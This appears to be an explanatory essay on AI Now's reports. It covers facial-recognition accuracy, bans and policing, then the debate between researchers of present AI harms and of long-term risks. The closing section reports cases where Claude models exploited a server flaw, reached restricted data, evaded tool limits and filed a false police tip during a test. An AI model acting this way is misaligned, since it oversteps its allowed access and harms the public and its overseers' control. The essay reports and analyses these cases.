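Whittaker and colleagues evidently mistook a share of the errors for an error rate. Their 5% may be the error rate for all members, which Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots* put at just over 5%. Rekognition was about two and a half times as likely to mismatch a member of color as a white member, not eight times. That gap is still unlikely to be due to chance.

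The result also depended on the user's choices. The ACLU kept Amazon's default setting, which accepts a match at 80% confidence. Amazon replied that police should use a stricter setting and that it had found no false matches at 99%. It also said that police should use the software only to "narrow the field", according to MIT Technology Review's *Lawmakers will look more closely at facial-recognition software*. But the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, a Rekognition customer, told Gizmodo in 2019 that it did not use a confidence threshold.

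Searching a larger database also produces more false matches. The ACLU's test involved about 13.4 million comparisons (535 faces against 25,000), so its 28 false matches were roughly two per million. Washington County had at least 300,000 mugshots. At the same error rate, a search of that collection would produce about 0.6 false matches on average, and a search of ten million photographs would produce about 20. A program can therefore be very accurate in each comparison and still regularly give police the wrong person.

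Facial recognition has become much more accurate. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the best programs failed to find a person who was in the database in 4% of searches in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. NIST reported in 2019 that, when comparing two photographs, many programs falsely matched Black and East Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, but that some of the most accurate programs showed little difference. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives funding from technology companies, took this as proof that bias is a defect of poor products. He opposed bans and favored accuracy standards for government purchases and a warrant requirement for tracking people's movements.

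Police do not always use the best products, though. In December 2025 the Home Office published National Physical Laboratory tests of the program British police used to search their national database. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement without significant bias. In the United States, Ban the Scan's campaign page *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State* lists an April 2026 ACLU article on more than a dozen wrongful arrests that followed police reliance on facial recognition. The error argument still applies to particular programs and police forces, but it supports standards and checks better than a general ban.

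### The power argument

In January 2020, about a month after the last annual report, Meredith Whittaker urged a House of Representatives committee to halt facial recognition in sensitive settings (*Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker*, 2020). She said the software would still do harm even if it were accurate for everyone, because police, employers and landlords mostly use it on people with less power than themselves. She quoted the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, who called the technology "incredibly oppressive the more accurate it gets".

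The argument depends on how faces differ from other forms of identification. People can't easily change or hide their faces the way they can leave a phone at home, and a camera can scan a face from a distance without the person's knowledge. Software also removes a practical limit on police surveillance, the need for an officer to follow each person. Even software that never makes a mistake can therefore do harm, by letting whoever controls the cameras learn who attended a protest or visited a clinic.

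Whittaker's best example came from Atlantic Plaza Towers, a rent-stabilized apartment complex in Brooklyn, where the landlord proposed in 2018 to replace key fobs with facial recognition. Tenants feared errors, since most of them belonged to groups that such software often misidentifies. They also said the landlord had already used video footage to harass and monitor them, and a more accurate system would have made that easier. The tenants organized the opposition themselves, and AI Now wrote to the state housing agency in their support. The landlord dropped the plan in November 2019.

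Whittaker also cited error figures, and told Congress that police trials in London had an average error rate of 96%. That figure needs correcting because Big Brother Watch, the campaign group behind it, had counted false matches as a share of all matches, not of all the people scanned. London's police have since reported 962 arrests and ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people, from more than three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025. Mistakes are now very rare relative to the number of people scanned, and the power to check millions of passers-by against a watchlist has grown.

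Those arrests are also the best reply to the power argument. Police power can serve the public, and a general ban would give up whatever the scans contribute to finding dangerous people. Castro's warrant requirement is meant to keep that benefit while limiting surveillance. Its success would depend on the police obeying it and on outsiders being able to tell whether they did. Whittaker had reason for doubt. She noted that San Diego had installed cameras on street lamps to study traffic, and that police later used the footage in more than 140 cases without any oversight.

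### Bans, reversals and current use

The first American bans came before the 2019 report, so the report can't have caused them. San Francisco banned its city agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019. Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, followed that summer, and in October California banned the use of facial recognition with police body cameras for three years. Boston and Portland, Oregon, passed bans in 2020, and Minneapolis in 2021. Portland's ban also covers private businesses that serve the public.

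Some of these limits did not last. California's ban expired at the start of 2023. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in 2020 but allowed it again for serious crimes in 2022. In 2025 the Washington Post revealed that a private camera network had been sending the city's police live alerts about wanted people, despite the remaining restrictions. The Post had also found in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked other forces to run searches for them.

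In June 2020, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until a national law governed it. All three announcements came within weeks of the police killing of George Floyd, during nationwide protests that explain the timing better than AI Now's report does. Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely in 2021, but it introduced facial recognition to the consumer market through its Ring doorbells in December 2025. Whittaker had warned in 2020 that the company seemed to be planning this.

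Crawford and colleagues' proposal to extend biometric privacy laws to government has made little progress. Clearview AI, which built a database of faces from photographs on the internet, settled a lawsuit under the Illinois law in 2022 by agreeing not to sell access to most private companies in the United States. It could still sell to police outside Illinois. In 2024 Illinois weakened its law by limiting damages to one payment per person, however many times a company collected the same data. The EU's AI Act does bind governments, forbidding police to use live facial recognition in public places except to find missing people, prevent terrorist attacks and locate suspects in serious crimes.

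US immigration agents have departed furthest from the right to refuse facial recognition that Whittaker and colleagues proposed in 2018. In June 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement was using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people when an agent points a phone at them. According to a government document the site later obtained, people can't decline a scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of citizens. Guerrero (2026), in *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition*, reported that immigrant advocates in New York were also worried about face and voice scans in businesses and apartment buildings. As of 2026, two city bills and four state bills would restrict these uses in New York.

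Congress has not passed the halt that Whittaker requested. In September 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal and four other Democrats reintroduced a bill to prohibit federal agencies from using facial recognition and other biometric surveillance, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). Kimery (2026) reported in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* that an agency would need explicit authorization from Congress to use such a system. Senator Edward Markey, one of the 28 members of Congress whom Rekognition had mismatched, co-sponsored the original version in 2020.

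## Present harms and long-term risks

The AI Now reports deal with *present harms*, which come from AI systems already in use. Other researchers study *long-term risks*, the dangers, including human extinction, that they expect from much more capable future systems. For about a decade, researchers in the two areas have argued over whether concern about future AI leads to neglect of people whom AI harms today. AI Now's founders have often said that it does, though more in their own essays and interviews than in the annual reports.

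### The 2016 Nature essay

Crawford made the complaint bluntly in a New York Times opinion piece in June 2016, two weeks before the first AI Now symposium. Warnings about superintelligent machines had attracted millions of dollars, she wrote, but "this hand-wringing is a distraction from the very real problems" of AI today.

That October she and the law professor Ryan Calo made a longer case in the journal Nature. Crawford and Calo (2016), in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, pointed out that hospitals, courts and employers were already using AI, although nobody had an agreed method for assessing its lasting effects on people. The summary under the title repeats the charge of distraction, but the essay itself is milder. It describes three common responses to AI's social effects as valuable but insufficient, even in combination:

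- Compliance, or "deploy and comply": a company follows the law and industry practice, and fixes problems when people complain. Google did this in 2015 after its image software labeled a Black couple as gorillas. Crawford and Calo objected that this leaves companies fairly free to test their systems on the public.
- Values in design: designers use focus groups and similar methods to learn what future users care about, such as privacy, and build the system accordingly. These methods usually assume that someone will build the system, so they are less help in deciding whether anyone should.
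- Thought experiments: people imagine a superintelligence that destroys humanity, or a driverless car that must choose whom to kill. The car scenario leaves out more practical questions, such as how safe the cars must be before they are allowed on the road, and whether the money would be better spent on public transport.

Crawford and Calo proposed adding *social-systems analysis*, which examines a system's possible effects on everyone involved at each stage, from the first idea through design and use to regulation. It draws on law, sociology and other disciplines, and may include consulting the people affected.

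Crawford and Calo's best example was a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well for most patients but rated those with asthma as safe to send home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, so the records showed few of them needing further care, and the model learned to rate them as low risk. The pattern in the data was real, but only someone who knew the hospital's practice could see why acting on it would be dangerous. Crawford and Calo wrote that the model "instructed doctors" to send these patients home, but in fact the researchers who built it noticed the problem in time and decided not to use their most accurate model on patients.

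Researchers concerned with long-term risks could have used the example equally well. A few months earlier, researchers at Google and elsewhere had published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which became an influential agenda for work on those risks. One of its five problems was how to keep a system reliable when conditions differ from those in its training data. Conditions at the hospital would have differed in this way if doctors had followed the model and stopped sending asthma patients to intensive care.

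### What the annual reports say

The annual reports are less combative than Crawford's essays. The 2016 report describes its symposium as complementing an earlier White House workshop on the safety and control of AI. The 2018 report preferred sector regulators to a national AI safety body because of doubts about expertise, which apply to any general AI regulator, whatever risks it deals with. The reports mostly leave long-term risks aside as a choice of subject, not as an argument that the risks are unreal.

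### Is there a fixed supply of attention?

The distraction argument needs three premises: attention and money are limited, talk of future catastrophe diverts them from present harms, and present harms deserve them more.

Attention and money are limited at any moment, but the total can grow, as it has in research. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences by their titles and abstracts. They counted papers as safety research only if they dealt with aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Ethics research covered discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms to people.

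| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |

Silva and Oduro argue that attention has shifted away from AI's harms to the public, especially harms to Black people. In their data, safety research grew much faster than ethics research, and only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups. But ethics research also grew, even as a share of all papers. The growth in safety research is also not a good measure of interest in extinction risk, because only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers over the six years dealt mainly with controlling AI systems, AI scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Most safety papers were about how models work internally, how to attack them, or how to train them to behave as intended, all of which is useful for today's products.

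### Does talk of extinction displace present harms?

The best experimental evidence is about public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with opening text about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated various risks.

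The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

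These results count against the idea that a few alarming headlines make the public forget about biased software, but they don't show whether years of such coverage would. People could also rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget or a legislature with a short session has to choose between them.

Foundations appear to have kept funding work on AI's present harms after talk of human extinction made headlines in spring 2023. In 2021, the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it granted the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current effects. Groups working on present harms might have received even more without the talk of extinction.

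The evidence on governments is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk were on subjects related to catastrophe, and one was on matters such as democracy and fairness. In February 2025 Britain narrowed the remit of its AI Safety Institute, renaming it the AI Security Institute and announcing that it would not focus on bias. The government gave national security and crime as its reasons, not extinction.

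In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models. Two weeks later he vetoed a bill that would have required human review when software disciplines or fires workers. Business groups had opposed the bill, and their opposition explains the veto at least as well as distraction by catastrophic risks does.

Companies' own safety rules are better evidence for the critics. Silva and Oduro note that most leading developers' frameworks require extra safeguards when a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or could escape human control, but not when it discriminates. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. Companies may deal with discrimination under other policies, but few have made it a formal reason to hold back a model.

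### Which should come first?

People who work on long-term risks usually reply by pointing to the stakes. Silva and Oduro report that when an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once humans are extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) responds to a Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. The essay appeals to the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it.

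Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5%. A research program that reduced the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would save, on average, about 800,000 of the roughly eight billion people alive today.

But nobody can check whether a program has had that effect, or whether 5% was a sensible estimate. Tammy Dobbs certainly lost 24 hours of home care a week, and officials could have restored them. Silva and Oduro add that the people who define "catastrophe" tend to leave out disasters that Black communities already live with. The choice of what to work on next therefore depends on how much good the work is likely to do, as well as on the size of the risk. Work on either present harms or extinction risk can do good, so neither automatically comes first.

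Others reply that the two concerns support each other. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, treats Hoes and Gilardi's results as proof that the distraction claim is false. A study of headlines can't prove that, but the first experiment gives the post some support, because people who had read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms.

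### Attempts to bridge the divide

Several researchers proposed dropping the division between near-term and long-term concerns. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Seth Baum argued that a more important split was between people who develop AI out of intellectual curiosity and people who want it to benefit society. He wrote that the second group could promote technical work, policies and better research norms that would help with both present and future AI. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the divide a mistake because the problems are connected.

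Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four questions: how advanced the technology is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are and how extreme. The same issue can be near-term on one question and long-term on another. Police facial recognition uses current technology and has led to well-documented wrongful arrests, but its effect on political freedom could be extreme, uncertain and decades away.

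AI ethics and AI safety researchers have mostly remained apart. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied 3,555 papers and found that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field. They used a language model to score how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two, and classified 95.4% as "disengaged". Only 59 papers substantially combined the fields, often on the question of whose values an AI system should follow. Thirty-two papers attacked the other field's approach, and ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to do so.

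Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't detect a refusal. A paper on making image software more robust, for example, may have no reason to discuss the dispute.

Co-authorship shows a similar pattern. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analyzed 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. They also warned that the links between the fields depend on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors from one field to the other. But the figure was still about 53% when they assigned the field labels at random, so the dispute between the fields does not explain most of this dependence. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both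 fields, which suggests that their interests overlap more than their collaborations do.

### The authors' later views

Whittaker's position hardened after she left AI Now. In June 2023, as president of the messaging service Signal, she called warnings about extinction a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that was diverting attention from the problems regulation needs to solve. In 2024 she and two AI Now researchers, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, argued that worry about AI helping people make biological or nuclear weapons had crowded out discussion of the AI that armed forces already use for surveillance and targeting.

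Crawford has continued to write about present harms. In a 2024 column in Nature, she called on lawmakers to act on the energy and water that AI consumes. The institute now focuses more on who benefits from predictions about future AI. *Artificial Power* (2025) argues that companies use the promise of human-level AI to shut down debate about what they are doing now.

This argument differs from the one about limited attention and has its own weakness, because a prediction can serve a company's interests and still be right. Some of the best-known warnings also came from people with less to gain, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

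Whittaker has also begun to warn about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In March 2025 she said that an agent would need access to a user's browser, credit card, calendar and messages to book a concert and tell the user's friends. She presented this as a threat to privacy, but people who study long-term risks also worry about giving AI systems such broad access.

### A false tip to the police

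In their Nature essay, Crawford and Calo quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who wrote that the real problem with computers was that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". This description fits the pneumonia model better than it fits current agents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. These actions took skill, and the problem was that Claude often worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

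In another case, on 18 July 2026, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police.

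The case is relevant to both sides of the dispute. It was a small present harm, because a company's test put false information about a real murder into a public tip line. It was also a failure of control, because the model did something its developer did not want and the developer did not stop it. On its own, the case is very weak evidence about extinction, but a more capable agent with the same poor judgment could do much more damage, which worries people who study long-term risks.

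A safety researcher would also ask why Claude submitted the form, while someone doing a social-systems analysis would ask why Anthropic ran the test on live websites, where the public had not agreed to take part. Crawford and Calo had worried about this kind of field testing in 2016. Fortune reported that Anthropic was changing Claude's training to make such behavior less likely. That addresses the model's part in the incident, but not the fact that the police knew nothing about the tip until the company told them 81 days later.
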